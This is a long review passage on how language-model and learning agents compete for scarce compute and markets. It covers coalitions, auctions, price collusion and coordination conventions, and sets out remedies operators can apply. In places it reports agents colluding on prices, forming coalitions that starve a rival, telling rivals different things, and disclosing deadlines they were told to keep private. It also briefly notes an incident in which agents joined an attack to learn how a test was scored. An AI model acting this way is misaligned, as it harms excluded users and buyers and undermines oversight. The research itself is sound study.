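*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed effects from making jobs scarcer. Five agents running on different small models spend energy on every token they generate. Larger models use more energy, with a thousand tokens using 30 units for a model with 4 billion parameters and 45 for one with 9 billion. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units. Those that answer the same question correctly split the reward, and an agent that runs out of energy shuts down. Before choosing a job, the agents recommend actions to one another. In competitive runs, each agent tries to maximise its own energy, and in cooperative runs, each tries to maximise the group's total.

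Cutting the number of jobs from 12 to 6 increased collisions, in which several agents chose the same job in one round. Collisions rose from 12.8 to 17.2 per run under competition and from 8.6 to 10.0 under cooperation. The next table compares the results under competition with what random choice would produce, estimated from how long the agents stayed active.

| Competitive runs | Collisions per run | Estimate for random choice |
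|---|---|---|
| 12 jobs | 12.8 | about 11 |
| 6 jobs | 17.2 | about 19 |
| 12 jobs, no recommendations | 21.0 | about 17 |

Competing agents that could exchange recommendations collided about as often as if they had chosen at random. Without recommendations, they seem to have collided more often, perhaps because several of them chose the same attractive jobs. Each average comes from only five runs, and the counts varied by four or five collisions from run to run, so small differences mean little. At most, the averages suggest that the shortage increased collisions because fewer jobs were available, without making the agents worse at avoiding each other.

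Having fewer jobs affected survival differently across agents. Under competition, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds with either number of jobs. With fewer jobs, Qwen3-8B lasted 9.2 rounds instead of 14.0, while Qwen3.5-9B lasted 7.2 instead of 5.2. Under cooperation, two of the smallest models earned more per unit of energy when there were fewer jobs. One rose from 0.91 to 1.27 and the other from 0.86 to 1.28. Both spent less energy deciding what to do, and Hansen and colleagues suggest that a shorter list made good jobs easier to find.

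Six jobs were still enough for five agents to have one each, so only the better-paid jobs were scarce. The number of 800-unit jobs fell from four to two per round. With four jobs or fewer in total, at least one agent would have had to share a reward or go without a job in every round, but Hansen and colleagues did not test a shortage that severe.

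## What arrangements do language-model agents make when they can bargain over compute?

Agents that can only send requests have few ways to decide who goes first. In a job-queue experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents with no other way to coordinate made 2.4 million requests in one run, and only 117 jobs got through. Kumar and colleagues gave their five coding agents an auction, private messages and a vote, so the agents could make deals about the one machine they had to share.

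### How a round works

Each of the five workers in the experiment is a pair of language-model agents. A solver tries to rebuild the program, and a negotiator obtains machine time for it. The solver can't run commands without a time slot. When it needs one, it chooses its next step, such as testing one function, and requests the number of seconds that step should take, up to 300. The request starts a round of negotiation with the other workers seeking time.

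Each negotiator first declares the queue position it wants, the slot length it needs and its bid in credits. The others can see these declarations, and each negotiator adds an argument for its place. The negotiators can then message each other privately. Finally, each ranks all the candidates on a ballot. They are instructed to rank mainly by bid, but no formula forces them to. The scheduler runs the slots in the agreed order, and if a worker finishes early, the next one starts at once.

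Every worker that gets a slot pays its own bid, whatever its position in the queue. Two workers that each bid 350 credits both pay 350, even though one of them has to wait. Time spent waiting in the queue counts against a worker's deadline, but time spent negotiating doesn't. If all five workers' deadlines count down at the same time, they share 25 minutes on one machine, an average of five minutes each, which is the maximum length of a single slot.

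A run has up to four tasks. For each new task, the workers get a different program and a fresh 1,000 credits. They keep their own notes and a report on what went well or badly in the previous task.

### Favours and rules

In one run with the model GLM-5.3, two workers both wanted to go first in the third round. One gave way, and the other promised to support it the next time they tied. They tied again in the fourth round, when each bid 350 credits for a 240-second slot. The worker that had made the promise sent messages arguing for its own task, but in its final reasoning it put its partner first because "the commitment pays out now". Keeping the promise meant waiting at most 240 seconds, or 16% of a 25-minute deadline.

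Some workers gave way without asking for anything in return. In a run with GLM-5.2, the highest bidder offered 300 credits for a 200-second slot but let a rival that had bid 250 go first. The rival needed 175 seconds and had less than one second to spare. A third worker, which had also bid 250, needed 90 seconds and had 245 left. Neither of these two could have finished if the workers had followed the bids, and the highest bidder's decision to give way let one of them finish.

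The workers could arrange this only because they told each other their deadlines, despite instructions to keep them private. A worker could have exaggerated its urgency, and the others would have had no way to check.

Other agreements applied to the whole group. In a run with Kimi-K3, the workers built up a list of tie-breakers and cited it in later rounds. They ranked equal bids by shorter slot, then nearer deadline, then task seniority. In one round, a worker declined first place because seniority was the only rule in its favour.

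Three rounds later, the same list produced a poor schedule. Two workers had each bid 1,000 credits. One needed 120 seconds and had about 225 left, and the other needed 150 and had 152 left. The tie-breakers put the 120-second slot first, which left the other worker about 32 seconds, too few to be useful. In the reverse order, the worker with the longer slot could have used all 150 seconds and the other about 75. The worker with the longer slot asked for an exception. Its rival objected, saying that it had accepted the rule when it lost a place under it, and two other workers also favoured keeping the rule.

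How much the agents relied on rules depended on whether they could change their bids during a negotiation. When they couldn't, the prevalence of making or citing rules fell from 48% in the first task to 37% in the third. When they could, it rose from 33% to 73%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that agents found it costly to keep revising their bids and turned to rules instead. But negotiation didn't count towards the agents' deadlines, so any such cost must have come from something else, such as higher bids.

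### Which models made deals?

Kumar and colleagues tested eight models, using the same model for all the workers in a run. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which each kind of behaviour occurred in the first task. The GLM models come from Z.ai and the Kimi models from Moonshot AI, both Chinese companies.

| Model | Trading favours | Forming a coalition | Staying loyal to it | Protecting a reputation | Excluding an outsider | Shortest job first |
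|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 11 | 30 | 2 | 44 |
| Kimi-K3 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 50 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

A coalition here is an explicit agreement between workers that covers future rounds. Only the four newer, larger models formed coalitions. The other four mostly used ordinary scheduling rules, such as running the shortest job first, which they could have learned from operating systems textbooks. With every model, workers also argued about price in nearly every round, as the instructions required, so the deals supplemented the auction.

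Size alone doesn't explain why some models formed coalitions and others didn't. Kimi-K2.6 has about a trillion parameters and formed none, while the two GLM models have about 750 billion and formed many. At its maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna used a wider range of scheduling arguments but still made no deals.

The percentages depend on how language models classified the negotiations. A model first suggested more than 30 categories after reading the transcripts and research on bargaining. The researchers reduced these to 21 by hand, and three models then sorted the rounds into them. One of the three, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also among the models studied. A few misclassified rounds could change the smallest percentages considerably. In one set of 125 rounds with Kimi-K3, for example, 3% would be only about four rounds.

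This method can also miss unspoken deals. Two workers that took turns without mentioning it would not count as a coalition. This matters because some models wrote far more than others. In the first task, GLM-5.3 workers sent private messages in 62% of rounds, while GPT-5.6 Luna workers did so in only 13%. The table therefore shows which models negotiated alliances openly, but it can't rule out silent coordination among the rest.

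### What happens without a memory?

When GLM-5.3 agents could remember earlier rounds, they traded favours in 18% of rounds and formed coalitions in 27%. Loyalty to coalitions and concern for reputation each appeared in 6% of rounds. Without memory, all four figures fell to zero.

Part of this result follows from the design. An agent can't honour a deal it can't recall, and Kumar and colleagues instructed agents without memory not to claim that anyone had said something earlier. The drop in new coalitions is more informative, since offering a deal requires no memory. Agents with memory made such offers even in the first round of a run, when they had nothing to look back on. The researchers conclude that agents make these offers only when they expect a long-term benefit, but this comparison used only one model.

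The experiment's memory system also helped deals last. When the history grew long, a language model summarised the older rounds. It had instructions to keep conditional promises almost word for word, along with any rule the workers had agreed on for ties, and to drop most of the rest. Agents that remembered only past bids and positions might have made fewer deals or abandoned them sooner.

The negotiators were also told that the same workers might meet many times and that the history could show what persuaded the others. Nobody told the agents to form alliances, but they had a private channel, a reason to expect future meetings and a reliable record of promises, all of which may be absent when agents just happen to share a server.

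### Extra credits and bidding wars

Kumar and colleagues gave one of the five workers 1,500 credits per task instead of 1,000 to see whether it would dominate the others. In the next table, a worker "wins" a round if it gets first place.

| Richer worker's remaining credits | GLM-5.3: rounds won | GLM-5.3: average bid | GPT-5.6 Luna: rounds won | GPT-5.6 Luna: average bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 66% | 45% | 472 | 84% | 1,136 |
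| 33% to 66% | 25% | 239 | 33% | 300 |
| Less than 33% | 11% | 81 | 53% | 176 |

With GLM-5.3, the richer worker bid high at first and won often, then ran short of credits, lowered its bids and rarely won until the next task began. It won 34% of rounds overall. An even share would be 20% with five competitors and 33% with three, and the number of competitors varied by round, so it is unclear how much the extra credits helped.

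GPT-5.6 Luna kept its advantage for longer. Its early bids averaged more than 1,000 credits, which no rival could match. Kumar and colleagues call this a durable advantage and report that the worker rarely ran low. That is hard to reconcile with the bids, because winning once at the average price would use up three quarters of its budget. The 33% in the middle row comes from only three rounds.

The median winning bid also rose between the first and last quarter of a run, from 350 to 625 credits with GLM-5.3, from 300 to 875 with Kimi-K3, and from 750 to 1,000 with GPT-5.6 Luna. A budget of 1,000 credits covers two slots at 350 credits each, but only one at 625. If all the workers double their bids, none of them moves up in the queue and they all run out of credits sooner.

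As bidding became more competitive, agents traded fewer favours and did less to maintain their coalitions, but this doesn't establish that one change caused the other. Winning bids also rose with GPT-5.6 Luna, which never formed an alliance, so bids can escalate without an alliance breaking down. Unequal budgets may have contributed to the higher bids. With GLM-5.3, the average bid fell between the first and last task when budgets were equal, but rose when one worker had a larger budget.

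The reports that workers received between tasks may also have weakened the alliances. The instructions for writing them required a list of failed strategies to avoid, and defined a strategy as a failure unless the worker finished its program. No model finished a program in the first task, so every deal in that task counted as a failure. In a later task, a GLM-5.2 agent told another that, according to both their reports, "rotation deals and late positions destroyed our deadlines". Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that these reports could explain part of the decline.

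Workers also changed their bids when time ran short. Kumar and colleagues gave them different deadlines, from 10 to 25 minutes. At first, GLM-5.3 workers that were short of time bid more than the others, averaging 101 credits against 46. In the third task they bid much less, 70 against 225, and in the fourth the two groups were nearly level. The researchers suggest that agents had learned to recognise when they could no longer finish and stepped aside. This frees the machine for workers that can still use it, although an agent's owner might have preferred the agent to keep trying.

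### Did the alliances shut anyone out?

Kumar and colleagues classify a coalition as exclusionary if its members favour each other over a worker with a similar claim. Such coalitions appeared in at most 6% of rounds with any model. Huang and colleagues count an agent as excluded only if it is unable to finish, which is much more serious than losing a place in one round.

The distribution of first places shows little sign of a lasting monopoly. In runs where workers couldn't revise their bids, the most successful worker came first in 25% to 28% of rounds, compared with an equal share of 20%. A worker that won one round won the next 34% to 39% of the time, which is close to chance if about three workers compete. But these figures cover only GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, not GLM-5.2, which formed the most exclusionary coalitions.

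A deal that gives each worker a turn can also fail if a turn comes too late for the worker to finish. The GLM-5.2 agent that complained about rotation deals had queued for more than 1,000 seconds during the previous task. It pointed out that the other agent had also waited, for 772 seconds, and had never compiled its program.

A few agents told two rivals different things to stop them from uniting. Kumar and colleagues found this in fewer than 1% of rounds with GLM-5.2 and not at all with the other models.

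It is unknown whether the deals helped or harmed the group as a whole. Finished programs alone can't show this, because the tasks are so hard that even the best model on the public leaderboard fully solves only 4.5% of them. Kumar and colleagues say that answering the question would require comparing the deals with missed deadlines, partial progress and each worker's share of machine time, and testing the whole arrangement against a central scheduler. In one of their examples, letting the most urgent worker go first saved a slot, but in the Kimi-K3 run the tie-breakers favoured a schedule that would waste more than a minute.

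### Would the agents make deals without a shortage?

None of the conditions removed the shortage, so the experiment can't show whether the deals depended on it. A useful control would give each worker its own machine and leave the messages and votes in place.

One round with Kimi-K3 suggests that some of the bargaining would continue. Three workers had to agree on an order, but two of them had no time left and had asked for slots of zero seconds, so the order made no difference to anyone. Two of the workers still exchanged several messages about it. They then switched to each other's proposals at the same moment, so they disagreed again, and one announced that it would make no further changes. A single round is weak evidence, but agents with a channel for negotiation may use it to make rules even when there is nothing to divide.

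Some behaviour may also have been a response to the experiment itself. In their private reasoning, GLM-5.3 agents that had run out of time sometimes wondered whether someone was testing their honesty. The published examples all come from workers with zero seconds left, so they don't cast much doubt on the deals that workers made earlier.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents that were meant to work in isolation also improvised rules for shared files. Shortage does not seem to have been the main cause, because Greenblatt reports that agents most often said they joined the attack at the centre of the incident to learn how a test was scored.

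### An alliance that starved a third agent

Huang and colleagues set up a queue for a graphics processor, with no auction. The three agents, A, B and C, start in that order, and each must run its six-hour stage before its four-hour one. The processor costs $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour for the next 24. Each stage must fit within one price period.

Each agent starts with $180, exactly enough for the first stage at the cheap rate. Finishing that stage earns it $500. The second stage costs $120 at the cheap rate but $600 at the higher rate, which is more than the agent has. An agent therefore needs ten hours at the cheap rate to finish its job, and the cheap period has room for only two agents to finish.

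After completing a stage, an agent goes to the back of the queue. It can also "guarantee" one other agent, which moves that agent to the front. It can't move itself up, so it can gain a better place only if another agent helps it. The rules lead to these results:

| Order of stages in the cheap period | Cheap hours used | Agents that finish both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queue: A, B, C | 18 | None |
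| Alliance without a fee: A, C, A, C | 20 | A and C |
| Alliance with an $80 fee: A, C, A | 16 | A |

In the ordinary queue, each agent completes its first stage, but the two cheap hours that remain are too few for any agent to complete its second. If A and C move each other up, both finish and B gets nothing. Huang and colleagues call this a monopolisation failure. It is bad for B, but no schedule finishes more jobs, because all three cannot finish.

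The alliance appeared in several of the six trials. In four of them, A guaranteed C after its first stage. C returned the favour in four and moved B up in the other two. A sometimes explained its choice as "Creating an ally", but in other cases it reasoned that moving C up would unsettle its competitors without any loss to itself. An agent can therefore make the same move to gain a partner or to disrupt its rivals.

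A never guaranteed B, but a guarantee would have changed nothing because B was already next in line after A's first stage. The lack of one is therefore little evidence of A's attitude to B. A could only change C's place in line, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules create incentives for an alliance between A and C. The agents still had to notice the opportunity and return the favour, but six trials are too few to estimate how reliably they would do so.

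The alliance requires three guarantees: A moves C up, C moves A up, and A moves C up again. By the third guarantee, A has already finished both stages and gains nothing from helping C. Without a fee, A also loses nothing, but with a fee of $80 per guarantee, it would have to pay for a favour that nobody could repay. A did not pay, so C completed only its first stage despite having helped A finish. The airlines in the earlier pricing experiment faced the same problem in their last step, when nobody could punish a price cut.

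Huang and colleagues report fewer monopolisation failures with the fee. Under the stated rules, though, the fee did not help B. When A finished, B was next in line with four cheap hours left, but its first stage needed six. At the higher rate, that stage would have cost $900, five times what B had. Only one agent finished instead of two, and the last four cheap hours went unused. The researchers can miss such a run because they record a monopolisation failure only when some of the agents use up the entire cheap period.

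The researchers varied only the fee, so this test also lacks a control condition with abundant compute. With 30 cheap hours, all three agents could finish in the ordinary queue and would gain nothing by guaranteeing each other. If A and C still formed an alliance, scarcity could not be the reason.

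## Does the coordination survive when the agents were trained apart?

Most of the learned collusion and conflict described so far arose between agents that trained together. Companies are more likely to train their software in a simulator and then release it among rivals' software. How far the laboratory results carry over therefore depends on how agents behave with others they did not train with.

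| History of the agents | What they have in common | Evidence on whether they coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained together | Policies that have adapted to each other | Most pricing experiments and most games with shared resources |
| Same method, trained apart | The learning method and its settings | Several pricing experiments and a card game, but little on sharing capacity |
| Copies of one language model | The same weights | Many experiments, some of them with limited capacity |
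| Models from different developers | Much of the same training text | A few experiments, mostly with small models |

### Colluding sellers meet new opponents

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained 250 pairs of Q-learning sellers at each of eight cost levels, in a market like Calvano and colleagues'. The sellers took more than two million rounds on average to settle. By then, their average profit was 70% to 87% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, depending on their costs.

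The researchers then froze the policies and paired each seller with one from another training run that differed only in the random numbers used. Average profits fell to about the competitive level within the first 1,000 rounds and stayed there however long the sellers played. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later found a similar drop. When the new opponent also had different costs, the collusion index was 72% lower on average than in training. Much of what remained was extra profit for the seller with the lower costs, which is weak evidence of collusion.

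Coordination returned when the sellers could keep updating their estimates, even without random experiments. Their profits already exceeded the competitive level in the first 1,000 rounds. Once their policies had settled again, profits were between 65% and 88% of the way to the monopoly level, even for sellers with different costs. But settling took so long that Eschenbaum and colleagues doubt it would be feasible in a real market.

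### Overfitting to a partner

A policy overfits when it works in the exact conditions of its training but fails in slightly different ones. In this experiment, the conditions included the partner's habits. Suppose sellers can charge a low, medium or high price, and two training runs produce these policies:

| Prices in the last round | Sellers from run 1 charge | Sellers from run 2 charge |
|---|---|---|
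| Both high | High | High |
| Both medium | Low | High |
| Both low | High | Medium |
| Anything else | Low | Medium |

In either run, a price cut leads to one round of punishment, after which both sellers return to the high price. When a seller from run 1 is paired with one from run 2, the first responds to a price cut by charging the low price and the second by charging the medium price. This combination counts as "anything else" under both policies, so the sellers repeat those prices forever. They collude only if both start at the high price. The other eight possible starting points all lead to the same repeated low and medium prices.

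Eschenbaum and colleagues found the same problem in real policies. Two pairs of sellers had settled on the same high price, and one pair returned to it from every starting point. When the researchers combined a seller from each pair, the new pair could end up in several pricing patterns, but it never settled on the price that both sellers had charged in training.

Simpler policies carried over better. When sellers could see only their own last price, they did almost exactly as well against sellers they hadn't trained with as against their training partners, but their profits were high only at some cost levels. Once frozen, such a seller also can't react to a rival's price cut, so the rival could undercut it without punishment.

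Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for companies that coordinate the *design* of their algorithms. Friedrich and colleagues infer that companies could train their sellers separately and align only the general set-up, which would probably be legal. But in the main experiment, sellers with identical methods and settings still competed. To lead to coordination, a common set-up would also have to produce simple policies or allow more learning after release.

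### How quickly can strangers learn to collude?

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, studied sellers that keep learning after release. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning sellers, then rematched each seller with a new partner. Without further learning, some of the new pairs earned less than they would have by competing.

The researchers then treated the choice of software itself as a game. Each company could choose among ten combinations of starting policy and learning speed, and the researchers looked for equilibria in which neither company would gain by switching. They measured the results after 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. In one equilibrium, the companies' profits were about 70% of the way to the monopoly level, and in another about 50%. Pairs that had trained together exceeded 80%.

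This is much faster than the results of Eschenbaum and colleagues suggest. One likely reason is that sellers in the 70% equilibrium used a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.15. They also started with profit estimates as high as if they were already colluding. Most prices then earn less than the seller estimated, so it keeps trying others. With lower starting estimates, sellers adapted less and colluded less.

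Differences in cost were a bigger obstacle. When one seller had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8, collusion did not last, because the lower-cost seller did better by competing. Calvano and colleagues had found strong collusion with an even larger cost gap, but their sellers trained together with the same settings. Real competitors seldom have equal costs, so collusion between separately trained sellers may be harder to sustain than the equal-cost results suggest.

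Luo and colleagues also tested sellers built on language models, which can carry a written history of earlier play into a new market. Sellers with a more collusive history tended to keep colluding or start again, even after an opponent had exploited them.

### Two good conventions that fail together

Buyers are better off when separately trained agents fail to collude, but a failure to coordinate helps no one when two robots have to settle which goes first. Machine-learning researchers use the term zero-shot coordination for the ability to work with an unfamiliar partner without time to adapt.

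Suppose two programs share two servers that can each handle one program at a time, and each program has a serial number. In one company's training, the program with the lower number learned to use server A and the other learned to use server B. In another company's training, the lower-numbered program learned to use B and the other A. Either convention prevents collisions between programs from the same company. But when one program comes from each company, they collide every time. If the first company's program has the lower number, both go to A, and if it has the higher number, both go to B. Two programs that chose at random would collide only half the time.

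*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull one, and they score only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. Agents from separate runs agree about one time in nine, so they average 0.11. They would score 0.9 if they both chose the odd lever, which is the only one they can single out without having trained together.

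The researchers' method, other-play, shuffles the labels of equivalent options separately for each agent during training, so that agents can't rely on the labels. They tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. Ordinary agents averaged 24.0 out of 25 with their training partners but only 2.5 with agents from other runs. In one failed pairing, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play raised the average score with agents from other runs to 15.3, and to 22.1 when combined with an additional training task.

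Methods that avoid arbitrary conventions work best when every agent uses them. According to *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), agents trained this way fail with partners that rely on such conventions. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds that removing the conventions doesn't give agents a way to choose what to coordinate on when several options still look alike, as identical servers do.

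Agents trained apart need a shared convention more when machines are scarce. Two agents that choose at random between two identical machines collide 50% of the time. With 20 machines they collide 5% of the time, so they hardly need a convention.

The experiments on learned territories described earlier did not test whether agents trained separately would still divide up the space. A territory held by force should be more likely to persist among such agents than one held by mutual avoidance, because a beam works on any intruder, while avoidance requires both sides to have learned the same border.

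### What language models already have in common

Language models from different developers are trained on much of the same text, including text about queues, property and scheduling. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two people who had lost each other in New York would go to meet, and called the obvious answers "focal points". Because of their shared training text, the models may have focal points in common before they interact.

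Kumar and colleagues found some sign that coordination could survive separate training, since all eight of their models sometimes argued for running the shortest job first. But every run used a single model, so the experiment can't show that different models would agree on when to apply a rule. Kimi-K3 agents appealed to the nearest deadline in 30% of rounds, and Claude Opus 5 agents in only 3%. If a short job competed with an urgent one, two models could each cite a sensible rule and still disagree about which job should go first.

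In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how conventions form among copies of one model. They repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. Each agent chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if its partner chose the same one and losing 50 if not. Agents could see their last five encounters but did not know they belonged to a group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group eventually used a single letter.

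When the full alphabet was available, groups settled on "A" because most agents chose it from the start. Without that focal point, separate groups of the same model could settle on different letters, so copies of one model can develop incompatible conventions. Groups settled on some letters more often than others, and these letters differed between models.

Testing a single copy would not reliably predict what a group of copies will choose. In one test with two letters, M and Q, agents with no history chose M 51% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third encounter, they chose M 56% of the time, and the preference kept growing as they met more partners who used it.

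Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different letter from the rest of the group. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. So when two groups merge, the larger group's convention may not prevail. However, ordinary newcomers might change their behaviour, unlike the added agents.

Critics have objected that such results can't be distinguished from models repeating their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that the aim was to study how agreements between pairs grow into a convention for the whole group. Common training data would help agents that meet only once, since it could let them agree without earlier contact. More recent work, such as *Indirect tipping* (2026), also uses groups of identical models, so it can't show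 whether different models would agree.

### When copies need to act differently

Agents in the letter game succeed by making the same choice, but agents that share limited capacity often have to make different choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 copies of a model one job each and a choice of two servers. In one test, they fixed the early rounds so that nine jobs remained for the last round, when server A could complete six and server B two. A status report still listed A as unavailable, but all nine agents saw a record showing that A had just completed a job.

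In all 24 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 in which agents knew that A could recover and would then stay available, all nine chose A, completing six jobs and leaving B idle. Any one agent would have done better to choose B, where it was certain to succeed, than A, where its chance was six in nine. But the agents had the same weights and the same information, so nothing determined which of them should switch. If each had independently chosen B with a probability of two in nine, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. With a shorter version of the status report, GPT-6 Luna agents chose A 74% of the time and completed about 7.3 jobs.

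Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. In some groups every agent had the same number, and in others each agent had a different one. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, giving agents different numbers spread the requests across the servers and increased the number of completed jobs. Yet the overall share of agents that chose each server barely changed.

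This is possible if the copies treat the number as a label. Suppose each copy chooses A if its number is seven or lower and B if it is higher. If every copy has a five, they all choose A, and if every copy has a nine, they all choose B. If the copies are numbered one to nine, seven choose A and two choose B, which completes the maximum of eight jobs.

### Mixing models over a limited resource

Johnson mixed models from OpenAI, Meta and the research group EleutherAI, and concluded that model diversity increases overload when capacity is scarce. Diversity does look harmful compared with the coin flippers, which did best under scarcity. But it looks helpful compared with identical agents that learned, which could herd together in groups of up to seven and, by Johnson's calculation, overloaded the system more than any other population.

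The developer mattered less than the disposition Johnson assigned to each agent at the start. One of Meta's models consistently joined EleutherAI's models rather than Meta's other model. But these small models did not reason about the shared resource, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can. Mori and Johnson tested more capable models from three developers but did not compare mixed groups with unmixed ones.

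When different models could exchange messages, strong models influenced weaker ones in Curvo and colleagues' fishery, but Hansen and colleagues' competing agents still collided about as often as they would by chance.

Evidence suggests that sellers using different pricing software compete, as landlords who used different programs did in Calder-Wang and Kim's study. Luo and colleagues tested a second learning method, UCB, which favours prices that look profitable or that it has rarely tried. Sellers that used UCB colluded more than those that used Q-learning. But against most of the UCB strategies, a company would have earned the most by using Q-learning that started from random estimates, so it had a reason not to match its rival's method.

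Kumar and colleagues say mixed populations are an open question for their shared machine. They warn that people who use cheaper agents could be at a systematic disadvantage if those agents can't join the alliances that newer, larger models form.

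## What can those who run shared compute, APIs and markets do about it?

People who run a shared machine, a marketplace or an API (the interface through which programs call a remote service) rarely control how their customers train their agents. But they can decide what the agents see, how much each may take and what happens when one requests too much. Researchers have tried some remedies on AI agents, mostly in small simulations. Others have long been used in ordinary software or human markets.

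| Setting | Tried on AI agents | Borrowed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Shared compute | Auctions, fees for favours, memory control on recorded runs | Quotas, fair sharing, lotteries |
| APIs | Cuts when total requests exceed capacity, labels that tell copies apart | Random delays before retrying, congestion control |
| Markets | Hiding rivals' stock, new opponents, forced price changes | Sealed bids, competition law |

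### Sharing out a machine

A quota for each customer stops a single agent from taking the whole machine, whatever deals it has made. But unused quota goes to waste, and equal quotas make little sense when one customer needs memory and another needs processors.

In 2011 Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness as a rule for this problem. A customer's dominant share is the largest fraction it holds of any one resource. The rule raises all customers' dominant shares equally until a resource runs out. Suppose a machine has 12 processor cores and 48 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Each of Ana's jobs needs 1 core and 8 GB, and each of Ben's needs 4 cores and 2 GB.

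| | Jobs | Cores | Memory | Dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 4 | 32 GB | ⅔ of the memory |
| Ben | 2 | 8 | 4 GB | ⅔ of the cores |

All the cores are then in use. If Ana and Ben had each received half the machine, Ana could have run three jobs and Ben only one.

Ghodsi and colleagues proved that customers can't gain by misstating their needs under this rule. If Ben claimed 24 GB per job, each job would count as half of the memory, and he would get room for one job instead of two. But customers can gain by opening extra accounts. If Ana had two accounts, her share would grow to the equivalent of 5.6 jobs, and Ben's would shrink to 1.4. Because agents are easy to copy, an operator should give shares to owners rather than to individual agents.

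Equal shares can also leave everyone with too little. In Huang and colleagues' queue, three agents each needed ten of the 20 cheap hours on a graphics processor. With equal shares of six hours and 40 minutes, every agent could complete its first stage, but none could complete its second. If the operator drew lots for two ten-hour places, two agents would finish, and each of the three would have a two-in-three chance of winning a place. An alliance couldn't improve those odds unless the winners could trade their places.

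Operators can also draw lots for every slot. Under lottery scheduling, which Carl Waldspurger and William Weihl introduced in 1994, each program holds tickets and the machine draws a winner. This prevents any agent from keeping first place permanently, but an agent can lose every draw. If five agents with equal numbers of tickets compete for five slots before their deadline, each has a 33% chance of getting none, whereas a fixed rotation would give each of them exactly one.

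Charging for priority, unlike a lottery, can take urgency into account. In Kumar and colleagues' auction, every worker that got a slot paid its own bid, and winning bids rose during the runs. An alternative from auction theory is to charge each agent for the delay it causes others. Suppose agent A needs 100 seconds and loses 3 credits for each second it waits, while agent B needs 200 seconds and loses 1 credit per second. Putting A first costs B 100 credits, less than the 600 A would lose by waiting for B. A therefore goes first and pays 100 credits, and would pay the same if it bid higher.

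This rule is vulnerable to the favours that Kumar and colleagues observed. If B reports that it loses nothing by waiting, A pays nothing. B was going to come second anyway, so helping does it no harm, and A can return the favour next time. Charging for the favours can also backfire. The $80 fee in Huang and colleagues' queue meant that one agent finished instead of two.

### How much memory do coding agents need?

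Quotas are especially awkward for coding agents, whose needs change quickly. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 144 runs in which Claude Code, a coding agent, worked on software tasks with one of two language models. The agent program itself used a steady 185 megabytes (MB) of memory. Commands such as test suites raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB.

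On a machine with 128 GB of memory, an operator that reserves 2 to 4 GB for each agent's peak can host only 32 to 64 agents, and most of the processor time goes unused. Setting the memory limit near average use would be worse, because the operating system would kill the agent during a burst and the agent would lose everything it had worked out. Restarting is slow and doesn't reliably lead back to the same solution. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent solved it differently each time.

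Agents can share memory safely if their demand rarely peaks at the same time. Zheng and colleagues report that demand is at its peak less than 2% of the time. If 64 agents each peaked 2% of the time, independently of one another, more than five would peak together only about 0.2% of the time. But if one event, such as an update to a shared library, made them all run tests at once, they could need as much as 256 GB. Similar agents are therefore a risk here for the same reason as in the attendance games.

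The AgentCgroup system gives every command its own memory limit. When memory runs short, it slows or freezes low-priority commands instead of killing them. An agent can declare how much memory a command will need, and it receives a plain-language explanation if the command fails for lack of memory.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentCgroup by replaying the recorded memory use of three sessions, one of them high-priority. With 1,100 MB available for a combined peak demand of about 1,233 MB, an ordinary set-up killed one of the low-priority sessions. With AgentCgroup, all three finished, and the high-priority session took only 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, AgentCgroup cut the high-priority session's tail latency (the delay that only the slowest 5% of memory requests exceed) by 29%, from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

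The second test had slightly more memory than the sessions' combined peak, so it involved only mild competition. The sessions were also recordings, which can't respond to the rules. A live agent might learn to declare a high need for every command, and another might use the explanations to find a way to run its tests with fewer resources. The experiment shows that the limits work technically, but not how agents would behave under them.

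### Why do retries prolong an outage?

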